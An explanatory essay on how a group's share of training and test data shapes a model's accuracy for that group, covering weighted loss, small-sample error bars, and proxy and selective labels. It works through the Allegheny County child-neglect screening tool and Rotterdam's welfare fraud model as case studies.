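# How Uneven Data Availability Shapes Which Populations AI Systems Are Tested and Optimized On

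## How a group's share of the data becomes its weight in a model

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples. A model that predicts loan defaults starts with a bank's past loans, a speech recognizer with transcribed recordings, and a chatbot largely with text people have put online. Some people leave far more usable records than others: users of public services, drivers and couriers on delivery platforms, English speakers, people who post a lot, and raters, whom companies pay to compare or score a system's outputs. Developers fit their systems to these people and mostly test on them too, but the finished systems are also used on everyone else.

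The *target population* of a system is everyone it will be used on or will affect. The *recorded population* is the people about whom usable data exist. A group's *data share* is the fraction of the training or test examples that comes from that group. The target and recorded populations can differ even if nobody decides to leave people out. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how researchers build datasets, quotes a data scientist on a common approach: "if it is available to us, we ingest it."

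### From a person to a test score

A group's weight in a model can rise or fall at several stages, starting with whether an institution or device records its members at all. The Alan Turing Institute's *Bias Self-assessment and Risk Management*, a guide for project teams, gives examples of both overrepresentation and underrepresentation. Deprived groups that depend on a social service may be overrepresented in its data, so a heavily recorded group is not necessarily privileged. Older people without smartphones are missing from data collected through an app.

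The next step is to draw a sample from the records. ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs used to develop much of modern image recognition, took about 45 percent of its images from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes how classifiers trained on ImageNet did worse on pictures of, for example, bridegrooms when the pictures came from Pakistan or India.

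Each example also needs a label, the answer the model should learn to give. The clerk, judge, doctor or paid annotator who supplies it may not treat all groups alike. In a case Suresh and Guttag mention, supervisors who watch one group of factory workers more closely will record more mistakes for that group, even if it makes no more than the others.

The last two points are training and testing, where a group's share of the data directly sets how much its errors count. Women with darker skin made up 7.4 percent of the images in Adience and 4.4 percent in IJB-A, two standard face benchmarks, so a system that failed on them lost very little of its overall score on either.

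### Training as a weighted average

Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, until the average error on the training examples is as low as the procedure can get it. The measure of error is the *loss*. In the ordinary version every example counts once, so one can sort the examples by group without changing the total:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_g \alpha_g \, L_g(\theta)$$

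Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L_g$ for the average loss on group $g$'s examples, and $\alpha_g$ for the group's share of the data, which is its weight in the overall loss. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) split the loss over the target population in the same way, but weight each group by its share of that population. When the two shares differ, the developer is not minimizing the average loss over the target population.

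Take the smallest possible model, one that must give the same number to everybody. Group A supplies 90 percent of the data and the right answer for its members is 0. Group B supplies 10 percent and the right answer is 1. With squared error, training minimizes

$$0.9\,\theta^2+0.1\,(1-\theta)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta = 0.1$, which is B's data share. A's loss is then 0.01 and B's is 0.81, and the average is 0.09.

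| Loss and data shares (A/B) | Fitted number | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average over the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error, 90/10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Squared error, 50/50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Absolute error, 90/10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

With absolute error (the plain distance from the right answer), group B has no influence on the fitted number, which is 0 as long as A has any majority, even 51 to 49. The choice of loss therefore determines whether a minority has a little influence or none.

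A developer who knows the groups can change the weights. Importance weighting multiplies each example by its group's population share divided by its data share. If B were really 30 percent of the population, each B record would count three times and the fitted number would move to 0.3. But a few people would then represent many, so the result would depend heavily on who was sampled. Reweighting to the true population also doesn't help a group that really is small. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group making up 5 percent of the population is likely to get a less reliable model even under perfect sampling. Another method, group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. In the toy case, the fitted number becomes 0.5 and A's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.25.

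That trade-off exists only because the toy model outputs the same number for everyone. If the inputs distinguish A from B and the model can use them, it can output 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and the best solution no longer depends on the groups' shares. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) explain in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that a minority is at no disadvantage if the same rule is right for everyone, but does worse if the right rules differ and the model is too inflexible to represent both. A flexible model could represent both, but training may fail to find them because there are few minority examples to learn from and the majority still dominates the average. They think this happened in an earlier study of chest X-rays, where the models were probably flexible enough to serve men and women equally well but still did worse on whichever sex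 was in the minority.

The weights can also change over time. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied services that developers retrain on data from the remaining users, where users are more likely to quit the more errors they encounter. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and nearly equal accuracy. One group became slightly smaller by chance, so the next model fitted it slightly worse and more of its members left. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from that group. This effect depends on users being free to leave, as bank customers may be but welfare recipients usually are not.

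### Test scores for small groups

Overall accuracy on a test is also an average weighted by each group's share of the items. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 950 from group A and 50 from group B, and a model answers 95 percent of A's items and 60 percent of B's correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 60, or about 93 percent. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the model gets 40 percent of B's items wrong.

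The headline score also influences development. Because A has 19 times as many items as B, one point of accuracy on A raises the score as much as 19 points on B. A rival model with 96 percent accuracy on A and 45 percent on B would score slightly higher overall, so a team that picks models by headline score would pick it.

The remedy is *disaggregated evaluation*, which means reporting results separately for each group. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, motivate it with an extreme case: 90 items from one group, all correct, and 10 from another, all wrong, for an accuracy of 90 percent. But splitting the score leaves B with only 50 items. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

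$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}}\approx 0.14$$

so B's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent. For A the margin is about 1.4 points. To bring B's margin down to that level a tester would need well over 4,000 items from B. The data that would have helped in training are missing from the test as well, and often for the same reason.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error beside every score, which would at least show readers that B's score comes from 50 items. However, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that the standard formula usually makes error bars much too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a group has ten items and the model answers all of them correctly, the formula gives a margin of error of zero.

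Testers tend to drop very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). The paper's statistical model pools information across groups and gives usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Reporting by group is also largely voluntary. In a comparison of documentation standards, *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) lists it as "recommended" in model cards, the summaries that developers publish with a model, and "optional" in benchmark standards.

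### How much more data helps

If a group does badly because it has few examples, the obvious fix is to collect more. Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for how far this goes:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$, and $n$ is the total across all groups. The first term shrinks as the group's own data grow, and the second shrinks as data from any group are added. The floor $\delta_g$ doesn't depend on the amount of data. The constants $\sigma_g$ and $\tau_g$ set how much the group's own data and the total data matter, and the exponents $p$ and $q$ set how quickly the two terms shrink as data are added.

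If the groups differ only in size, the training mix that minimizes average loss over the whole population gives small groups more than their population share, because extra examples from a large group reach diminishing returns sooner. With $p = 1$, the best data shares are proportional to the square roots of the population shares, so a group that makes up 10 percent of the population should supply 25 percent of the data. On these assumptions, even someone who cares only about overall accuracy has reason to over-sample minorities.

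Rolf and colleagues varied one group's share of the training data from zero to 100%, holding the total size fixed, on five datasets covering photographs, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and census incomes. Across the middle of that range, the overall loss barely changed, but the losses for individual groups could change considerably. The fitted constants also varied a good deal between datasets. In the photographs, a group's loss depended almost entirely on its own examples. In the skin images, patients aged 55 and over gained almost nothing from images of younger patients, though younger patients did gain from images of older ones.

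The formula is more useful for thinking about data shares than for planning them. When the team used small pilot samples to estimate the best data share for a planned 40,000 book reviews, the estimates ranged from nearly zero to 82 percent, depending on the pilot. The formula also implies that extra data never hurts, but one of the team's own experiments contradicts this. A single study had contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that study out raised the score on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

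Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, ran a broader version of the sliding-share experiment and also found power-law fits unstable. Their main result is that a group's share of the data affects performance much more in some cases than in others. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data (the data for a last round of training on the task) included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor the model's poor results on that group before fine-tuning predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share.

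The distance between a model's internal representations of two groups, among cases with the same correct label, predicted how much the balance of training data between them affected performance. One example is a model that must sort red or green handwritten digits into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the model represents red and green digits alike, so training on one colour carries over to the other. It represents digits above and below five differently, so each of those groups needs its own examples. In two large radiology models, balancing the fine-tuning data by sex or race changed little, while balancing by the type or angle of the X-ray added about three percentage points.

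This is good evidence that demographic balance is not a cure-all, but weaker evidence that balance is unimportant, since the tasks were all yes-or-no classification and the groups were broad. Alloula and colleagues warn that a null result for white versus non-white patients does not establish the same for ethnicity in general, and that someone could misuse their findings to avoid paying for data on marginalized groups.

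### Errors that more data leave in place

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give the most useful account of what sits in the floor of such curves. They split a group's expected error into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

*Variance* is the error that comes from training on one particular sample rather than another, and more examples reduce it. *Bias*, in the technical sense used here, is the error that remains because the model's predictions, averaged over many possible training samples, still differ from the best available prediction. A different kind of model may reduce it. *Noise* is the error that even the best predictor would make from the recorded variables, and only measuring something new about people can reduce it.

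B's loss of 0.81 in the toy example is all bias, so adding ten million records in the same 90/10 mix would leave the fitted number at 0.1. A model that could give each group a different answer would remove the loss entirely.

Chen and colleagues found all three in real data. Their model, which used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. That gap shrank by 40 percent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but their fitted curves suggest that some of it would remain even with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41 percent of the high-earning women and 16 percent of the high-earning men, perhaps because the recorded variables predict men's managerial pay better, and finer job categories might help. For book reviews, errors were larger on books by women, and they estimated that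 more reviews of women's books could close the gap completely.

In their hospital data, a larger share did not guarantee greater accuracy. The model predicted deaths among intensive-care patients, 70.8 percent of whom were White, but its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 percent. Petersen and colleagues describe a related case in chest X-rays. For some diseases, a model trained only on women still performed worse on women than on men, possibly because breast tissue obscures part of the image. A low data share is therefore a reason to suspect a problem, but someone still has to check what kind of problem it is.

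### Proxy labels and selective labels

So far the labels have been correct and available for everyone. Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two colleagues to show what can happen when they are not correct. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. Her co-worker has a model that rates job applicants and seldom picks women. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes because his labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

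A rating of this kind is a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity used in place of what one wants to predict. Arrests are similarly used as a proxy for crimes, and the cost of care as a proxy for the severity of an illness. If a proxy is off by a different amount for different groups, a larger data share only makes the model learn the error more precisely. Petersen and colleagues note that when the test labels contain the same systematic error as the training labels, nobody can detect it from the test score.

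*Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only for people selected by an earlier decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from a job with a small-loans company, where repayment data existed only for applicants whom loan officers had approved. If a model was stricter than the officers, the data showed whether the additional applicants it would have refused had defaulted. There was no such data for the additional applicants a more lenient model would have approved, because they never got a loan.

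Suppose loan officers refused 400 of 1,000 applicants and the model would have accepted 100 of those 400. The records don't show how many of the 100 would have repaid. If all of them would have, the model avoids 100 mistakes that the officers made. If all would have defaulted, it makes 100 mistakes that the officers avoided. More records from approved borrowers would not narrow this range without assumptions about the people refused. Randomized trials of different approval policies can narrow it somewhat.

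Medical researchers have long studied a version of this problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it arises when doctors find out who has a disease only among the patients they chose to test. Rotterdam's welfare fraud model is another example, since it learned from people the city had already investigated.

### Optimized on and optimized for

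A system is *optimized on* a group when training fits its parameters to that group's data, and *optimized for* a group when its objective is to benefit that group. The lending model is optimized on approved borrowers, but if the lender trains it to avoid losses, it is optimized for the lender.

The formula for the training loss implies that a system will tend to predict labels better for the group that dominates its data. It does not imply that the system "favours" that group, as people often say, because whether the group gains depends on how the predictions are used. A speech recognizer that understands a group better helps its members. A model that better predicts which of them will miss a payment may help the bank more than it helps them. Adding the group's records raises its weight $\alpha_g$ but does not change how the loss is defined or who chooses it.

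The same records can serve opposing interests, depending on which mistakes are treated as more serious. In the loan example, D'Amour observes that a default mainly hurts the lender and shows up in the accounts, while a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant and goes unrecorded. Suresh and Guttag similarly note that in predictive policing, police may care most about not missing a dangerous person, while the people they police may care most about not being flagged by mistake. With chat models, the people who supply the data may also differ from the people the model is meant to help. Developers often pool paid raters' comparisons into one *reward model*, which predicts the output people would prefer and then guides training, but those raters may not resemble the eventual users.

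## Child neglect screening in Allegheny County and the records of public services

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million residents, uses a statistical model to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The model uses *administrative data*, the records that public agencies keep to run their services. People who depend on those services leave the most records, and a long record can lead to an investigation. The county introduced the model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. The county Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described it in the present tense in late October 2026.

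### From a hotline call to a score

A case starts when someone calls the county about a child. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report of abuse. Reports of neglect, a category that also includes truancy and parents' drug use, make up about four-fifths of the total. A call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator for these reports, and the tool informs only that decision.

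The screener enters the children and adults in the household, and the software looks them up in the county's Data Warehouse. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the tool draws on 21 sources, including child welfare files, jail bookings and records of publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment. A team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan built the model from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, with about 800 variables to choose from. The model now predicts only whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, the department wrote in a 2024 review of research. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The developers dropped that outcome because a repeat report can have causes other than serious abuse or neglect.

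The software converts each child's predicted probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers five percent of the predictions in the developers' test data, so a score of 20 puts the child in the top five percent. The score is a rank, but it's easy to misread as a probability. Fewer than half of the children who score 20 are later taken from home.

Screeners see one result per family, set by the highest-scoring child. If any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screen shows a "high-risk" label instead of the number, and the default decision is to investigate. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default, and often do. The investigators who visit the family do not learn the score.

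Before Allegheny County adopted its screening tool, screeners could look up hundreds of data elements but could hardly use them systematically on each call, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners at that time turned away 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and sent investigators to 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. "Risk" here is the model's own estimate, so these figures partly restate that the model and screeners disagreed. Later outcomes gave the model some support. Among children the county did investigate, about half of the highest-risk group entered foster care within two years, compared with 1 percent of the lowest-risk group. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also examined what happened when a fault produced wrong scores, and found that screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely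 than the wrong ones they were shown.

### Families who pay privately

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks set out the main objection to the data in Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*. Wealthier parents may hire a nanny for help with their children or see a private doctor about an addiction, and neither leaves a record in the county's data warehouse. Eubanks argues that the tool therefore overstates the danger in poor households and may miss abuse or neglect in professional ones.

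Many of the model's variables are 1 if a person appears in a given county database and 0 otherwise. A parent who was treated for addiction at a private clinic gets a 0, and so does a parent who never needed treatment, so the model cannot distinguish between them.

When the county holds nothing about a family beyond facts such as age, gender and address, the tool gives no score at all. This happened with about 10 percent of referrals as of April 2017. The county's answers to frequent questions also list how often each kind of referral led to an investigation under the first version of the tool, from August 2016 to November 2018:

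| Score category | Investigated |
| --- | --- |
| Mandatory (highest scores) | 61% |
| High | 47% |
| Medium | 42% |
| Low | 31% |
| No score | 23% |
| All referrals | 41% |

Families with no score were less likely to get a visit than families with any score, even a low one. Screeners may find an empty file reassuring, but the reports about these families may also have been milder, and some of the families may have been new to the county. The families with no score are also not the same group as the private patients Eubanks describes. A parent with a private therapist and one old county record still gets a score, computed from a nearly empty file.

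### Whether receiving benefits raises a score

In January 2018 *Wired* printed an excerpt from Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, and the county replied with a statement disputing several of its key points. In her February response, Eubanks (2018) wrote that Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data office, had told her, "We definitely oversample the poor," but had added that the data could still help protect children.

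The county says that using services doesn't always count against a family. It reports that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits such as food or cash assistance was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. The effect depends on who in the household received the service, what kind it was, and how recently and for how long. Eubanks interpreted the county's statement to mean that benefits raise the score for the other 55 percent.

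That doesn't strictly follow, since benefits may not change the score for some of those families. But the county doesn't say how many scores go up, and pointing out that benefits lower the score for a minority is a weak reply to the criticism that they raise it for most.

The 45 percent figure also addresses a narrower question than the one Eubanks raised, because it compares families whose files are otherwise alike. A family on benefits is more likely to have other records in its file, because low-income parents also get their mental health care and addiction treatment from public programmes. Testing her argument would require comparing a publicly served family with a privately served one whose children are in equal danger. The warehouse doesn't hold the privately served family's records, so it can't be used to make that comparison.

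They also argued about overrides. The county had acknowledged that staff overrode the tool in about 30 percent of the cases it classed as highest risk, and Eubanks took this as evidence of a high error rate. The figure measures how often supervisors disagreed with the tool. Supervisors decide before anyone has visited the home, so an override can't establish whether the supervisor or the tool was right.

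Eubanks had asked for the model's weights, which determine how much each variable changes a score, but the county and its contractors had refused. By September 2020, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) was offering the weights on request. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained them in 2021.

### What the auditors found in the variables

For *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that does statistical work on rights abuses. The auditors had the model's weights, de-identified referrals from 2010 to 2014, and three months of live data from early 2021, so they could recalculate scores and retrain the model with some variables left out. The county has since replaced the version they analysed, but they believe several of the design choices they criticise carried over.

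The auditors paid particular attention to "ever in" variables, which mark whether someone in the household has ever appeared in a given system. A parent who once qualified for public benefits, even just by enrolling in Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), is permanently flagged. The auditors say the model treats such parents as riskier. This supports Eubanks's argument, at least for this later version, even though the developers had by then dropped some benefits data because its format had changed.

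| "Ever in" records | Black households | Other households |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

The figures cover households that someone had reported, and a household counts as Black if the county recorded at least one person on the referral as Black. They show how common each flag is, not how much it adds to a score. The benefits row shows that 80 to 97 percent of households in the training set had used, or at least qualified for, a public programme. The flag therefore can't do much to rank households against each other, and the developers had few families without such a history to learn from. The probation flag is rarer, and Black households carry it three times as often.

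Were these variables worth having? The developers judged their model by its *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one child who later entered foster care and one who didn't. Ignoring ties, the AUC is the chance that the model scores the first child higher:

$$\text{AUC}=\Pr(s_{\text{removed}}>s_{\text{not removed}})$$

With all its variables, the model had an AUC of 0.739, meaning that it correctly ranks about 739 of every 1,000 pairs made up of one case with the predicted outcome and one without. When the auditors retrained it without the juvenile probation data, the AUC was 0.737, or about two fewer pairs per 1,000. Removing only the "ever in" variables also gave 0.737. Removing the "ever in" variables, the probation data and the mental health data together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

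The ACLU concludes that keeping the probation data was a policy choice, because the models with and without it were almost equally accurate. By that reasoning, someone should have to justify keeping a variable if removing it loses little accuracy. This seems right, but the same retraining suggests that dropping variables won't narrow the racial gap much. Among referrals with five or more individual records, the full model recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Without the "ever in" variables, that gap of 17.4 percentage points fell only to 15.6, presumably because the remaining variables carry much of the same information.

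The rule that a family takes its highest child's score does more. Scored one by one, Black and other children were spread fairly evenly over most of the scale. Once the auditors applied the household rule, 33 percent of Black households came out as high-risk, compared with 20 percent of others. Part of the reason the rule pushes scores up is plain arithmetic. A single child has about a 15 percent chance of scoring 18 or more, and if siblings' scores were independent, a family of three would have a chance of

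$$1-0.85^3\approx 0.39$$

Real siblings share most of their records, so the true rise is smaller. But household size doesn't account for the racial gap, since the auditors found higher average scores for Black households than for other households of the same size.

### Racial gaps before and after the tool

Screeners were making unequal decisions before they had the tool, so none of this shows that it made decisions worse. Three studies compare decisions with and without a tool of this kind, and all three point towards smaller racial gaps with one. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a 2023 summary of work the county commissioned from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince at Stanford, presents the three results together. Each figure is the share of the original gap between Black and white children that disappeared, and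 an asterisk marks a result unlikely to arise by chance.

| Study | Investigations | Cases opened | Removals | Hospital stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (Allegheny) | 32% | 92%* | 100% | not studied |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues (Allegheny) | 46%* | 91%* | 73%* | not studied |
| Grimon and Mills (Colorado), earlier version | 50%* | not studied | not studied | 56%* |

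The county calls the agreement striking, but the "100 percent" for removals is only a suggestive estimate, because the Stanford evaluation marks only the result for opened cases as statistically significant. The evaluators compared about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021, mostly during the pandemic. They adjusted for differences between the two groups, but they measured the combined effect of the tool and the policy changes that accompanied it.

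*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) has a stronger design. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool. The study uses more than 100,000 referrals to test whether the gap between Black and white children changed when the county introduced the tool. For opened cases and removals, it also compares the change with abuse reports, which the county must investigate regardless of the score.

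Their 46 percent figure comes from comparing Black and white children with the *same score*, after adjusting for the details of the report. The gap in investigation rates between these children was 5.9 percentage points, and the tool reduced it by 2.7. The overall gap was 10.9 points, and the tool reduced it by 2.0, or 19 percent. Which figure matters more depends on whether one trusts the score. If a score of 15 means the same danger for a Black child and a white child, differences between children who both score 15 are hard to justify, and the 46 percent matters more. If the records behind the score are skewed, as the ACLU argues, then treating children with the same score equally can still mean treating children in the same danger differently.

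Much of the narrowing seems to have come from investigating more white families with high scores. It is unclear whether this is an improvement, since a visit may protect a child or frighten a family that was coping. Rittenhouse and colleagues say they make no claim about whether families ended up better off.

The best evidence on how such scores affect children comes from Colorado, where Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran a randomized trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams deciding whom to investigate could consult a score similar to Allegheny County's for some families but not for others. Children in the group with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. This result is important because hospital staff record injuries whether or not the child welfare agency has acted.

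The trial's findings on race are less conclusive than the county's table suggests. Grimon and Mills report in the February 2026 version of the paper that gaps in harm between groups roughly halved, but the changes were not statistically significant at conventional thresholds. Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample, and Grimon and Mills advise caution about the results for them. They did find that teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often. The Colorado score also used past child welfare records, so the trial doesn't test Allegheny's practice of adding jail and mental health files. The workers didn't simply follow the score. Grimon and Mills think it let them concentrate on what had changed in a family, and estimate that the score alone would have done worse than the workers using it.

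In some of the public argument about race, the two sides have been making different comparisons. In an Associated Press story carried by Medical Xpress (2022), Logan Stapleton, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said the tool was not decreasing the impact on Black families and called the county's claims misleading. Related work had found that screeners who disagreed with the tool produced smaller racial gaps than they would have by strictly following it. But screeners with the tool could still produce smaller gaps than screeners without it, which is the comparison the county relies on.

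All three studies include only families whom somebody has already reported. The two Allegheny studies divide these families by race, and neither compares families who have extensive public records with families who pay for private care. The trial does look at low-income children among these families. The evidence that racial gaps narrowed is fairly good, but it barely tests Eubanks's argument about private care.

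### Children nobody reported

The largest racial difference is in who gets reported, before screeners make any decision. About 13 percent of the county's population is Black, but roughly half of the neglect and abuse referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied involved a Black child. Eubanks, in Scientific American, cites county research in which people reported African-American families about three times as often as white ones. In an older study she mentions, screeners passed on for investigation 65 percent of reports about white children and 69 percent of reports about African-American and biracial children. Together, these figures put the ratio of investigations at about 3.2 to 1 (3 × 69/65). If screeners had passed on reports at equal rates, the ratio would still be about 3 to 1.

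Researchers disagree about how much of the difference in reporting is due to bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to suspect abuse when a child was Black, but also more recent work that attributes most of the difference to poverty and other risk factors. Either way, the tool can only rank the calls that come in. Pennsylvania also expanded the set of people who must call on 31 December 2014, which *AI Mismatches* (2025) lists as a source of inconsistency in the training data.

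The model predicts removal as a proxy label for harm. This label has a related weakness, because removal is a decision by officials. The county argues that the outcome is reasonably independent of the agency because a judge decides, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. But cases normally reach the judge because the agency has investigated, which makes these selective labels. Like the factory workers whose supervisors watch them more closely, a group that gets more visits will show more removals for the same amount of neglect, and a later model trained on those records will rate the group as riskier. The ACLU cites this feedback loop as a reason to distrust every accuracy figure for the tool, including the AUCs above. Keeping the score from investigators reduces the feedback but doesn't eliminate it, since the score still affects whom they visit.

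The county's current page says that the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years", which blurs the distinction between harm and removal. There is some evidence that the two are correlated. When the developers compared scores with hospital records, they found that 0.65 percent of children with a score of 20 had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of those with a score of 1. This is a useful check on the label, and a much better one than testing whether the model predicts removals, but it covers only children someone had reported.

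Deaths would be a harder test, but they are too rare to train a model on, although the county set the high-risk threshold to catch as many children at risk of fatal or near-fatal injury as possible. State law requires the county to review each death and near-death of a child, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Children, Youth and Families*. The important figure in those reviews is the number of children who had never been the subject of a call, because no threshold could have caught them.

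## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam keeps a file on each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, so its data doesn't leave out a group the way Allegheny County's leaves out privately treated families. But Rotterdam knows whether recipients broke the welfare rules only if it has investigated them, and it trained a fraud model on those people. Amsterdam developed a similar model more carefully but still dropped it after a pilot in 2023. Most of the public information about both models comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that ran its own tests on each.

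### Rotterdam's risk scores

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam chose which welfare recipients to investigate using a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status, language skills and caseworkers' assessments, some of which were about a recipient's appearance.

Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and the answers led to a number. The training procedure added trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model combined all 500 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

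Officials ranked the recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 a year from the top of the list. (Lighthouse Reports also describes the cut-off as the top 10 percent, which would be 3,000 people.) Some investigations involved only bank statements and proof of address. In others, investigators visited the recipient's home and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. A small error could cost a recipient part of their benefits or lead to a large repayment demand. The training label, "yes fraud" or "no fraud", didn't separate deliberate violations from accidental ones.

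The reporters took nearly two years to get the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data, but had accidentally left the data, without the labels, in the source code of some charts it sent.

To measure the effect of one trait, the reporters made two copies of the training data and changed only that trait. For gender, everyone in one copy became a woman and everyone in the other became a man. The average effect over $n$ people is

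$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(\text{woman},x_i)-s(\text{man},x_i)\big]$$

where $s$ is the risk score and $x_i$ stands for person $i$'s other inputs. This came to almost 0.02, which was enough to make women 1.25 times as likely as men to cross the high-risk line, set at the top tenth of scores in the training data. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. When the reporters changed all the inputs for Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to cross the line as people with good Dutch.

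Changing one trait at a time helps separate its effect from those of related inputs. Parents were over-represented above the cutoff by a factor of almost 1.7, but making everybody the parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from other inputs that tend to accompany parenthood, such as past relationships. This distinction is useful for repairing the model, but it makes no difference to parents, whose scores reflect all the inputs together.

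The method creates some unlikely profiles, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler. More seriously, the reporters didn't have the labels, so they couldn't check whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021.

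### Fifty-two people under 27

Age was by far the most important input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, or 0.4 percent of the total. People under 27 made up 6.93 percent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative training set of the same size would have had about 880 of them.

Even if those 52 had been a random sample of young recipients, they would have given only a rough estimate of how often young people break the rules. With half of them labelled as violators, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. They probably weren't a random sample, since the city's training data mixed people it had picked at random with people it had investigated because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a group it was looking into at the time. Lighthouse Reports could not tell which people in the data the city had picked at random. If tips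 uncover more violations than other methods, and most of the 52 came from tips, young people would look riskier than they are. Lighthouse Reports gives a similar example about women.

The age pattern doesn't depend on these 52 people alone, because scores fell steadily as the reporters raised everyone's age in ten-year steps. With so few examples under 27, the trees probably grouped the youngest recipients with people around 30. This grouping may have been roughly right or badly wrong for a 22-year-old, and 52 cases are too few to tell.

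There were also too many violators. About half the people in the training data had the label "yes fraud", compared with about 21 percent in a random sample of recipients, so the scores ran too high. If the excess of violators were the only problem with the data, one could correct a score $p$ as follows:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{0.21/0.79}{0.50/0.50}$$

The correction lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.21 and a score of 0.559 to about 0.25. It lowers every score without changing their order, so Rotterdam would have investigated the same 1,000 people. Because the city only ranked people, the excess of violators mattered little, but the shortage of young people could change who ranked highest.

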